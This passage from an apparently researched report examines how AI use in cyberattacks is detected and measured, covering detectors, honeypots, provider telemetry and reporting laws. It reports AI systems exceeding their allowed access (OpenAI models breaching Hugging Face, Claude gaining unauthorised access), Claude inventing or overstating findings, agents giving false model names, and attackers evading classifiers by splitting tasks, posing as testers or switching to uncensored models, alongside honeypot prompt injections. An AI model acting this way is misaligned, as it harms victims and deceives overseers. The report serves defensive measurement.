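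Two detectors built for code, DetectCodeGPT and GPTSniffer, labelled almost everything as AI, so their catch rate and false alarm rate were both near 100%. Their accuracy was 50%, because half of the samples for each AI system were AI-written. Accuracy alone would not distinguish these detectors from ones that guess at random. In the Rogan-Gladen formula, c − f would be about zero, so it could not be used to estimate the true share of AI-written code.

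General-purpose models did better, but their accuracy varied widely. GPT-5-mini, with no special training, was right between 76% and 96% of the time, depending on which system had written the code. When Djire's prompt told it to consider the code's wording and purpose first, its accuracy on code from the model StarCoder fell from 82% to 57%. Claude Sonnet 5, given the plain prompt, was right 71% of the time on ChatGPT's code and 33% on CodeWhisperer's. Gemini 3 Flash was right only 8% of the time on CodeWhisperer's code, much worse than guessing.

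This test is weak evidence for Djire's conclusion that detectors go out of date as models change, though the conclusion may be true. GPTSniffer's makers designed it to recognise ChatGPT's code, and it failed on that code too. All seven AI systems also predate the spring of 2024. And 18 human snippets are too few to measure the false alarm rate, which matters most. A detector with a false alarm rate of 10% would have about a 15% chance of getting all 18 right, and the example showed how much depends on whether that rate is 5% or 10%.

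*CoDet-M4* (2025) reported better results on what appear to be the same 126 AI snippets. Its detectors consistently recognised the code, including code from models not used in their training. But the test contained only AI-written samples, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. The test doesn't measure how often the detectors wrongly flag human-written code.

Larger studies support the pessimistic view of detectors for AI-written code. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) collected more than a million samples from 43 models and found that existing detectors did not generalize to kinds of code and programming languages outside their narrow training data. *AICD Bench* (2026), with two million samples from 77 models, argues that the usual tests overstate detectors' accuracy because the test code resembles the training code. In real use, detectors have to handle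 code from new models and code altered to evade detection.

Editing AI-written code also makes it harder to detect. *Argus* (2026), a paper on cheating in programming assignments, reviews earlier studies in which minor edits sharply reduced the share of AI-written code that detectors caught. In the same review, detectors that caught most AI-written code also wrongly flagged many people's own code. Attackers edit code for ordinary reasons, such as making a script work on a particular server, so editing would be a problem even if none of them were trying to hide their use of AI.

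*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven detectors of AI-written prose that had performed well on ordinary language and found that they did poorly on code. They may do better on phishing emails. But even when a detector correctly identifies AI-written text or code, an investigator could wrongly conclude that the attacker used AI. The attacker may have copied a genuine bank notice that the bank drafted with a chatbot, or used a hacking tool that someone else wrote with a model and posted online.

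Tests of authorship detectors on malware from real intrusions are hard to find, and there may be none. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) compared real malware samples with AI-written versions and ran the code in a sealed environment to see whether it behaved as intended. The AI versions often looked quite different from the originals but still caused the intended damage. This is a reason not to assume that AI malware has one recognisable look, but the paper gives no error rates for authorship detectors.

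One half of the missing test, measuring a detector's false alarm rate, would be fairly easy. Criminals wrote plenty of malware before capable language models existed, so running the detector on that malware would show how often it mistakes human work for AI work, at least for the programming habits of the time. Measuring the catch rate would still require real malware that had been proved to be AI-written.

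### PromptLock

Even when investigators can prove that a program uses AI, they may be wrong about the attack. On 27 August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program sent prewritten prompts to a freely available language model, which returned scripts to run on the infected machine. PromptLock decided whether to steal or encrypt data based on the prompts.

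Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and his colleagues at New York University's engineering school had built the program to demonstrate that a language model could carry out a complete ransomware attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. They called it "Ransomware 3.0", and it had not been used in an attack. The confusion began when they uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, Google's malware scanning site, where ESET found it, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

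On 3 September, ESET added a note saying that the researchers had contacted it and that their prototype closely resembled its samples. NYU Tandon says ESET learned the truth two days after the announcement, but the note came a week after the press release.

ESET's mistake about PromptLock was smaller than the headlines suggest. Its press release already called the program a proof of concept, and ESET was right that it used AI. The evidence was about as strong as a file can provide, because the prompts were inside it. ESET still maintains that the samples are the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is defensible if the label describes a program. But the label is useless for counting attacks, and PromptLock should be left out of any such count because no criminal used it and it had no victim. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*,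 the program doesn't work outside a laboratory.

In June 2026, nine months after the correction, a passage in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* on how AI helps attackers still listed PromptLock among the strains that forensic analysis had identified.

### Decoys that test their visitors

A honeypot is a decoy system that records the people and programs that attack it. Ordinary users have no reason to visit it. Its owner can plant tests that check for AI during an attack, which responders can't do at a real victim after the attack.

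*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a decoy server that the research group Palisade Research built to detect attacks by AI agents. It imitated a badly secured server that accepts remote logins. The researchers gave it 10 internet addresses in various countries, linked it to important-sounding domain names and listed it on search engines that hackers use. They also hid instructions in its welcome message, its files and its replies to common commands. One instruction was for any language model reading it to run a made-up command before continuing. Visitors that ran the command got a second request, designed to make an AI agent reveal its owner's instructions.

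An ordinary script can't follow a hidden instruction. A person can, but needs time to read it and type. In Palisade's trials, agents based on GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds. So a visitor who quickly obeyed the hidden instruction was probably an AI agent.

In about three months, the decoy in Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 interactions and 8 potential AI agents. With so few candidates among so many interactions, the false alarm rate must be extremely low, because even one false alarm per million interactions would produce about eight. One of the 8 potential agents followed the hidden instruction but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, and the researchers suspected it was a human playing along. By December 2025, the project's dashboard showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 visitors who had followed the hidden instruction, only 3 of whom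 had also answered fast enough to suggest an AI agent.

These figures may also miss agents. A model that pauses to reason would fail the speed test, and a model that ignores hidden instructions, as AI companies train their models to do, would never reach it. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found in *Say Shibboleth* that hidden instructions were generally unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5, and the trick reveals the trap to a capable agent that notices it. Palisade's count could therefore fall while the number of AI attackers rises.

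Pasquini and colleagues built a different kind of decoy, which holds something an attacker wants, such as fake passwords, and releases it only after the visitor names the model it runs on and writes some short documents, such as a risk assessment. They identify the model from the name it gives or, failing that, from its writing style. In tests with 15 models, they named the right one about 90% of the time. Using style alone, they were right about half the time, compared with 1 in 15 for random guessing. Another decoy correctly identified the software around the model, out of four candidates, in 92% of runs.

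If this worked on real attacks, it could supply the model's name, which responders almost always leave blank. But the researchers ran every attack themselves, and they included few of the leading closed models because most refused the tasks. The style classifier also always returns the closest match among the fifteen models it covers, so it would name one of them even if a human had filled in the forms.

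The agents also misreported their own names. In 32% of runs, the agent gave at least one false name without being told to, usually that of a retired model. One agent running Grok 4.6 sent 123 declarations under 69 different names and spellings. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the declared names were almost useless for identifying the model, but it could still be identified from the writing style in most runs.

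Amazon runs a much larger network of decoys, called MadPot, which records about two billion interactions a day. One decoy posed as a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which AI agents connect to outside tools. Antipov (2026) reports in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации* that a visitor carried out 94 actions there in 12 minutes and 42 seconds without a syntax error. It picked the tool for stealing cloud passwords 348 milliseconds after reading the list of tools. It tried five ways of getting the fake data out, changing its approach after failures. Its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed tactics.

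Amazon's analysts concluded with moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous AI agent. Their main argument was that a script could be as fast but couldn't use tools it had never seen. That argument isn't conclusive, because an MCP server describes its tools in a form that programs can read, so a script could search the descriptions for words like "credentials". The visitor's changes of method after failures are harder to explain with a script. But analysts who can choose among two billion interactions a day will also come across some very odd scripts. The headline of Faisal (2026), *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, leaves out the "moderate confidence".

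Confidence grades are common. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), for example, sorts its evidence that AI agents had used a web security service into higher and moderate confidence. Grading the evidence is more honest than a flat yes, but nobody can work out a false alarm rate for "moderate" judgements without checking how many past ones proved correct.

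Amazon has stronger evidence in another case. CJ Moses of Amazon reports that MadPot captured requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026, and that these contained the agents' operating memory from criminal campaigns. Such memory is much closer to a prompt log than to a pattern of behaviour.

### Attacks that never reach a decoy

Decoys mostly catch attackers who scan the internet for any weak machine. The thieves who robbed Binance chose particular engineers and courted them for weeks, so a decoy server would not have detected them. A fake login service doesn't receive phishing emails either, because those go to people. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that their decoy covers a narrow slice of the internet and misses attackers who go after better-protected targets. They also acknowledge that it detects only autonomous agents, so someone who gets exploit code from a chatbot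 and runs it by hand would count as human.

Some agents can also recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI penetration tester that identified common decoys in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the telltale signs, and in 19% when it didn't. The most capable attackers may therefore be the most likely to leave early, in which case a sample from decoys would make attackers look less skilled than they are.

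A decoy also has no data worth stealing. Its owner may learn whether the visitor was an AI, which steps it took and perhaps which model it used, but the harm is always zero. Decoys can therefore provide details missing from victims' reports, but testing whether benchmark scores forecast harm also requires data on harm, which victims can provide.

### Imitation

People and programs also pose as one another. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent in one week of October 2026. The visitors were trying stolen passwords in bulk, and every visit went to the sign-in page and failed. A count of AI traffic based on declared names would have included all of these visits. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026), written by the operator of a set of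 decoys, describes a similar case in which a single script rotated through the names of AI companies' web crawlers while it searched for passwords.

Attackers could plant false signs of AI use in code and emails as well as delete real ones. For example, someone who wants to look like a novice might imitate a chatbot's habits. These tactics would increase both false positives and false negatives, by an amount that changes whenever attackers learn what analysts look for.

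Pogorelec also describes a harmless case of the reverse, in which a real AI agent visited a telecom company's website disguised as an ordinary desktop browser, signing in and checking bills. The company's human customers took about two weeks to move to a new browser version. The agent's traffic went from almost none on the new version to about 98% in 48 hours, as it would if one operator had updated all the browsers at once.

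## What can AI companies see that victims cannot?

The telecom company had to infer from browser versions that an AI agent was visiting its website. If the agent ran on a commercial model, the company hosting that model had a record of every request. These usage records, called provider telemetry, can fill the columns that responders usually leave blank: whether the attacker used AI, which model and version, and for which steps. They contain much less about what happened to the victim.

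### From sign-up to ban

A new customer gives the AI company an email address and usually payment details, and the company can see the internet address behind each connection. The model runs on the company's servers, so the company receives every prompt and can keep it in a prompt log.

How much an AI company can see depends on how the attacker uses the model. In the attack on the furniture importer, the company's record ended with the text of the attacker's email. A coding agent leaves a much fuller record, because it runs each command the model picks and sends the output back so the model can pick the next one. If a command lists the files on a victim's server, the AI company receives that list too. On the earlier scale, a provider therefore knows least about level 1 attacks and most about level 3 attacks.

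Staff can't read millions of conversations, so programs called classifiers first score activity for signs of forbidden use, such as writing ransomware. Investigators then examine suspicious accounts and compare them with outside information. OpenAI (2025) linked a cluster of ChatGPT accounts to hackers whom the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had been tracking. At least one account's email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI tied other accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the account owners had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

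Like responders, classifiers have both a false-alarm rate and a miss rate. They can flag professional security testers, who ask models for many of the things that criminals ask for, and miss attackers who divide a break-in into small tasks that each look innocent.

### The 832 accounts

The most detailed public study of such records is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), in which three Anthropic employees, Guru, Moix and Klein, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account.

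Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement (moving between machines inside a network). Claude therefore helped mostly with preparing attacks.

These percentages describe 832 of the accounts Anthropic banned, not attackers in general. Guru and colleagues chose those accounts because their records held enough detail to classify, and they don't give the total number banned. Four in five of the chosen accounts had misused Claude Code, but agents leave longer records than chat windows do, so choosing accounts by detail would favour people who use agents. Someone who gave up after Claude refused two questions would probably not be in the sample.

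Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed to the harm they wanted, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero for any factor makes the total zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone scores 8 out of 10 for threat and 9 for the model's contribution, but 0 for impact because nobody knows of a victim. Multiplying these scores gives 0, while adding them gives 17 out of 30. Guru and colleagues chose to add because working malware deserves attention before anyone uses it.

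However, very different cases can get the same score. A thief who robbed a company with almost no help from AI might score 6 for threat, 1 for the model and 10 for impact, which is also 17. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure how concerning a case is and are "not predictions of whether an attack will be successful". A benchmark that predicted these scores perfectly could therefore still be useless for predicting harm.

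The study's main finding is that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, and it could account for the whole rise. Suppose that 600 low-risk and 600 medium-risk people misused Claude in each half-year. If Anthropic documents 200 low-risk and 100 medium-risk people in the first half, the medium-risk share is 33%. If it documents 200 and 255 in the second half, the share is 56%, although the attackers haven't changed.

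That is an extreme case, but Anthropic did expand its detection during the second half, after it discovered an espionage campaign in September 2025. The most common techniques hardly changed, and the median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves. Guru and colleagues point out that requests for work inside networks became more common, with account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a system) up 8.9%. This is some evidence of a real shift, but it comes from the same accounts, so a change in whom Anthropic caught would affect it too.

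In the Talos study, skilled attackers achieved much more with AI, but Guru and colleagues found that technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Talos looked at whether the tools worked and what the attackers achieved with them, whereas Anthropic counted what people asked for and rated how worrying it was, so a novice who requested 16 techniques and failed at all of them would still be counted as using 16.

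### Verizon's 793 actors

The telecom company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches, and its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) includes an earlier version of Anthropic's data. The study seems an ideal place to join AI company data with breach records, because Verizon collects those records from police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches.

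*Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) describes the Anthropic part of Verizon's report, which covers 793 people or groups who misused Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Fewer than 1% were rated high or critical risk. These are largely the same accounts as in the 832, so the rise to 56% "medium or higher" must be almost entirely a rise in medium. Verizon also checked how unusual the requested techniques were by counting the known malware that already used each one. The median technique had 55 examples, and under 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one example or none.

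That check compared the requests with a catalogue of malware, not with Verizon's breaches. Published descriptions of the analysis mention no attempt to link any of the 793 to a breach. Verizon's breaches took place between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, and the last four months of Claude accounts come after that, so the two sets overlap for only eight months. With the data as it stands, nobody can tell whether any of the 793 caused any of the 22,000 breaches.

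theCUBE Research's *Verizon’s 2026 DBIR and the Gap Between Risk and Response* (2026) reports that phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for first getting into a system. According to Munera, phishing was the way in for 16% of all breaches. These figures don't show that attackers with AI phish nearly three times as often, because the first counts requests to a model, which is an obvious tool for writing emails, and the second counts successful break-ins.

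Printing the two sets in one report has already misled people. Verizon (2026) announced that 31% of breaches started with attackers exploiting software flaws "in an AI world". That figure includes breaches that did not involve AI. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, wrongly reported it as the share of breaches that involved AI-assisted attacks, and Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* made the same mistake in its headline.

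### GTG-1002

The campaign that led Anthropic to expand its detection is the best-known case of an AI company finding an attack in its own records. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The human operators picked the targets. Software they had built then divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several Claude Code sessions at once. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and Anthropic eventually detected the campaign only because the activity was sustained.

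Anthropic counted about 30 targets and confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions, so it knew about failed attempts as well as successes. It could also see how Claude and the people directing it divided the work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack for it and exploring the system behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Each victim would have seen only a fast intruder using mostly ordinary open-source tools.

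Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80–90% of the work comes from the same records. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests and didn't publish the calculation. Any time the operators spent working outside Claude, such as building their software, would be hard for the company to see. Outsiders couldn't check the figures. Anthropic first said the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second".

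Even Anthropic couldn't rely on Claude's own reports in its logs. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so counting the successes it reported would give too many break-ins. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions but doesn't say how. There is also evidence that the operators handed their access to other teams after collecting what they wanted, and Anthropic couldn't see what those teams did unless they used Claude too.

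Critics objected that the published account contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Without them, a company could not check whether it had been a target, and outside investigators could not test the attribution to China. Anthropic did notify affected organisations and the authorities privately. File fingerprints might not have helped much, since the attackers relied on common tools, but server addresses would have, so the criticism seems fair on that point.

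Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), lists internet addresses and domains for several groups and gives more detail on results. For example, a French-speaking activist attacked 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got into at least 14. The report describes its cases as notable, not typical, so his success rate of at least one in three can't be generalised to other attackers. It also warns that how autonomously the AI acted is separate from how much harm was done, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. If that holds generally, a benchmark that measures how much a model can do alone will miss much of the harm.

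The September report also assesses uplift by the speed, scale and depth of the operations. But Anthropic's records cover only people who used Claude, so they provide no comparison group.

### What the other companies publish

Other companies choose different cases and work from different records.

| Company | Recent report | Cases | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Intrusions, scams, influence operations and four other kinds of misuse | Claude accounts |
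| OpenAI | October 2026 | Two influence operations | ChatGPT accounts |
| Google | May 2026 | Attackers' use of AI in general | Gemini accounts, investigations at victims, its own research |
| Microsoft | December 2026 | Intrusions at an internet provider and seven other organisations | Commands recovered from victims' systems |

OpenAI's most recent report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes no intrusions. It covers a fake research centre that Russians ran in Latin America and a set of invented Iranian journalists (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), lists eight cases of scams, targeting and propaganda, and also no network intrusions. OpenAI had described several groups of hackers in October 2025, and the logs that Talos collected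 from attackers' machines in 2026 included sessions with OpenAI's Codex. The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports therefore probably reflects what each company chose to publish, rather than a move by hackers from ChatGPT to Claude.

Google is in the best position to combine evidence from AI companies and victims, because it runs the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, whose responders investigate break-ins. It drew on both for its May 2026 report. The main discovery was a zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI and planned to use widely. Google thinks it may have prevented the attack by finding the exploit first. The case may therefore have had no victims, which makes it of little use for measuring harm. Another edition of the series, on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, also covers misuse of other companies' AI tools.

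Microsoft's December report describes the victim's side in detail but includes no prompts, while Anthropic's has the opposite gap. None of the four companies reports both the model version and the victim's loss for a set of attacks. Combining their cases wouldn't fix this, because the same group may appear in several reports under different names.

### What Hugging Face knew

In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had run the entire attack. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, which it had been evaluating internally.

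The case is a rare chance to compare a victim's judgement with the truth. Hugging Face correctly concluded that an AI agent was responsible. It had a log of more than 17,000 events, and used a language model to work out the timeline and identify which passwords and keys the intruder had touched. This isn't strong evidence that responders can generally spot AI, because attackers rarely take thousands of actions through many short-lived machines, and few victims would have logged them all.

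Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack or which model they had used. It considered a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and an unrestricted open-weight model, but both guesses were wrong. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the models included a pre-release system that OpenAI was running without its standard safety filters. No detector of writing style could have identified that system, because nobody outside OpenAI had samples of its output. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to the police, but its chief executive later said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

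If OpenAI had kept quiet, the row for this attack would probably still read "autonomous AI, model unknown, attacker unknown". According to The Record, it was unclear whether OpenAI would have found the attack itself if Hugging Face hadn't investigated. Linking the two companies' records depended on Hugging Face being well equipped and publishing its findings, and on OpenAI coming forward.

Even then the accounts didn't match. OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset that ran code on its servers. By the end of July, OpenAI had contributed to a 23-page report from Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI still planned to publish more after an internal review. The two companies were cooperating and both had logs, but they needed about two weeks to produce a joint account of one incident.

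A provider that counts blocked requests as attempted hacking can also mistake victims for attackers. During Hugging Face's investigation, staff first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, so no provider has a record of the rest of its analysis.

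The incident was not unique. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

### Stolen keys, resellers and second models

OpenAI at least knew the models were its own. When criminals use a model, the company's records can identify the wrong person. Programs use a hosted model through an API key, a code that identifies the paying customer. Anthropic's September report describes attackers who took such keys from their victims and used them to attack others. Someone using a stolen key gets the model for free, and the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

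The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. His software rotated between keys so that his requests blended in with those of their owners. Members of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other targets. A study that counted attackers by account would have recorded the victims who owned these keys as attackers.

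Many resellers buy or steal access to AI models and sell it on, so the provider sees the reseller's account and not the customers behind it. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' real Claude logins. A criminal who bought access from this group would believe that he had used Claude, so even the attacker can be wrong about which model he used.

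Many attackers also use models from more than one AI company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the people OpenAI banned were increasingly using several models, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that one actor may use different models at different points in an operation. If one company's model researches the target, another's writes the malware and a third's runs the attack, each company might rate the part it sees as low risk. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic says it could see only the use of Claude. It suggests that the case probably reflects how attackers use other leading models too, which may be true, but Anthropic can't confirm this from its own records.

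Open-weight models leave the largest gap in what AI companies can see, and this gap also distorts the companies' existing records. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, describes an attacker in the Talos logs who abandoned a censored model for an uncensored version, which did the task without objecting. If a hosted model had refused him, its provider's records would end with the refusal and look like a prevented attack. When a company tightens its safeguards, recorded misuse may fall because attackers have given up or because they have gone elsewhere, and the company can't tell which from its own telemetry.

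### Matching provider and victim records

For attacks that used hosted models, traces from the victim could connect the victim's records to the AI company's. For the furniture importer, the text of the email could have done this. The attacker's internet addresses or a list of commands with their times would also work. An agent's commands should be easy to match, because the same command appears in both records within seconds. An email would be harder to find if someone had edited it by hand before sending it.

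AI companies already match their records with other companies' findings by hand. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), traces from Korean-language ChatGPT accounts overlapped with the security company Trellix's findings on phishing attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. Anthropic's September report describes Russian spies who hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices, and notes that Microsoft had documented the same method in July. These matches connect groups and methods, but testing a benchmark would require matching individual attacks and including data on the losses they caused.

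The first obstacle is that a provider may delete its logs before a victim discovers the break-in, for example if it keeps them for 30 days and the discovery takes 50. Keeping all logs for longer would help, but almost everyone in them is innocent, and people tell chatbots about illnesses, lawsuits and unannounced products. A larger store of such conversations would attract thieves, and courts and governments could demand access to it for reasons unrelated to hacking. The European Union once required telephone and internet companies to keep records of everybody's communications for between six months and two years. Its highest court struck the law down in 2014 as a disproportionate intrusion into private life. That law covered who contacted whom and when, but not what they said, which prompt logs do contain.

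Another option is to keep records only for accounts that classifiers have flagged. This would protect privacy much better, but it would spoil the research. Matching would then work only for attacks that the provider had already noticed, and AI-assisted attacks that its classifiers missed would look like attacks without AI. A table for testing a benchmark would therefore undercount AI-assisted attacks, especially those by the attackers who are best at hiding.

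AI companies could compromise by keeping the full text briefly and a reduced record for longer. The reduced record might hold the time, the model version and a scrambled fingerprint of each command. To match a trace from an attack, the company would scramble it in the same way and compare the results, without needing the full conversation. The scrambling needs a secret key. Without one, anyone who stole the records could recover scrambled internet addresses of the older type (IPv4) by scrambling all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses and looking for matches.

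Victims have privacy concerns too. Hugging Face noted that analysing its logs on its own machines had kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. A victim that sends its logs to an AI company discloses details of its network to a firm that may be its supplier or competitor. Providers would also have to verify that anyone asking whether a model had written a certain text was a real victim or its investigator. Otherwise, an employer could use the service to check a job applicant's letter.

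With these precautions, matching on request seems defensible, and much easier to justify than keeping everyone's conversations for longer. It would still miss attacks that used open-weight models. If an attacker used stolen keys, it would identify the wrong customer but the right model version, which is enough for a benchmark because benchmarks score models.

Researchers would also need to see the results of each attack. Anthropic removes identities from its data and describes the victims as "an airline" or "a technology provider", so outsiders can't look up what an attack cost. A shared table could replace names with codes and exact losses with ranges. But few airlines hold tens of millions of passenger records, as the one in Anthropic's report does, so a reader who followed the news could probably identify it.

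## Why do incident reports rarely say whether AI was used?

To build a shared table like that, researchers would need the victims' half of the record, which governments get mostly from incident reports. Information about whether the attacker used AI is lost at several points between the break-in and the official statistics, some of them long before anyone fills in a form. The furniture importer from the earlier example illustrates this.

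### Attacks that stay secret

The importer learned of its attack because the attacker locked its files and demanded $400,000. A spy who only copies files gives the victim no such notice. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) puts the average time to identify and contain a data breach at eight months. By then, the AI company may have deleted the prompt logs that could have shown whether the attacker used its model.

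A company that discovers an attack has to decide whether to tell anyone. If it does, customers may leave and people whose records were stolen may sue, and the police will probably not catch the attacker. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 3% of incidents become public. The company's revenue, its industry and the type of attack all affect which incidents become public, so the public cases are not a representative sample.

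### Investigations that end early

The importer hires a responder to get the attacker out, restore the files and make sure he can't return. To do this, the responder needs to know how he got in, which accounts he controls and what he changed. She doesn't need to know whether a person or a model wrote the email to the clerk, and a client paying by the hour has little reason to pay her to find out. The recovery can also destroy the evidence, because the quickest way to clean an infected computer is often to wipe it. In the earlier case of the hijacked server, the Claude Code logs survived because someone copied the attacker's folder before cleaning the machine.

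Responders often fail to answer questions that matter far more to their clients than whether AI was used. According to Ali and Hicks, Mandiant did not know how the attackers had gained access in 34% of its 2024 cases.

Heavy workloads may make responders even less likely to record whether AI was used. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks that security teams will need structural changes to cope. If a rise in AI-driven attacks forces responders to move on to the next client sooner, they could identify a smaller share of those attacks as AI-driven.

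### Reports that lawyers keep short

In the US, a victim's lawyers often hire the incident responder, hoping that courts will treat the findings as confidential legal work. This doesn't always succeed. In 2020 a federal judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report on the bank's 2019 data breach to customers who were suing it, reasoning that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. Lawyers therefore have a reason to ask for a short report, or just a phone call. A statement that the attacker probably used AI would be easy to cut, because it is a guess that the other side's expert could attack.

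In public, victims may instead have an incentive to blame AI, because losing to an extraordinary attacker looks better than losing to an ordinary one. Egan and Nie recall that Australia's first online census crashed within hours in 2016. Officials speculated about a sophisticated espionage campaign by a foreign state, but months later investigators established that poor implementation had left the system open to an amateur attack. A company that blames AI in its press release may have no better evidence than those officials had.

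### What the reporting laws require

A small furniture importer would probably not have to report a cyberattack under any of the main incident reporting laws. If the same attacker had targeted a large, publicly traded hospital group, one or more of those laws could apply, depending on the country.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Item closest to AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US, final rule pending) | Critical infrastructure organisations | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Vulnerabilities exploited, and the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures |
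| Securities disclosure rule (US) | Companies with listed shares | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | Nature, scope and timing of the incident |
| NIS2 (EU) | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | Type of threat or likely root cause |
| NIS Regulations (UK) | Operators of essential services and some digital providers | 72 hours | Nature and impact of the incident |

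None of these laws lists the attacker's use of AI as an item to report. A victim could mention it under the item in the last column, but doesn't have to find out whether AI was used.

The reporting duties in the 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) still haven't started. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The proposed version would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026).

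The 72-hour deadline suits CIRCIA's purpose of warning other possible victims quickly, but three days into an attack, a hospital may know little beyond which of its systems have stopped working. CIRCIA requires updates when a victim learns something substantially new, but someone would first have to investigate whether AI was used. Even then, the victim may not learn enough. Hugging Face, for example, recognised that an AI agent had attacked it but needed OpenAI to identify the models.

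The files collected under CIRCIA could be more useful than victims' answers for identifying AI use. Under the rule that CISA proposed in 2024, a victim would submit a sample of any malware it had and preserve its logs and forensic images for at least two years. If the malware resembled LameHug, which got its instructions from a Qwen model, CISA's analysts could find the model's address in the sample even if the victim had not looked for it. Researchers outside government would see little of this evidence because CIRCIA exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests and CISA would publish only anonymised, aggregated findings.

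CISA already collects other reports, mostly voluntary ones, through an online form. CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the notice proposing the latest version, describes new questions about how prepared the victim was and which logs it could share. The notice doesn't mention AI, but it doesn't list every question either. According to Pogorelec's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026), people using the version released in November 2026 report whether the incident involved malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques or an insider.

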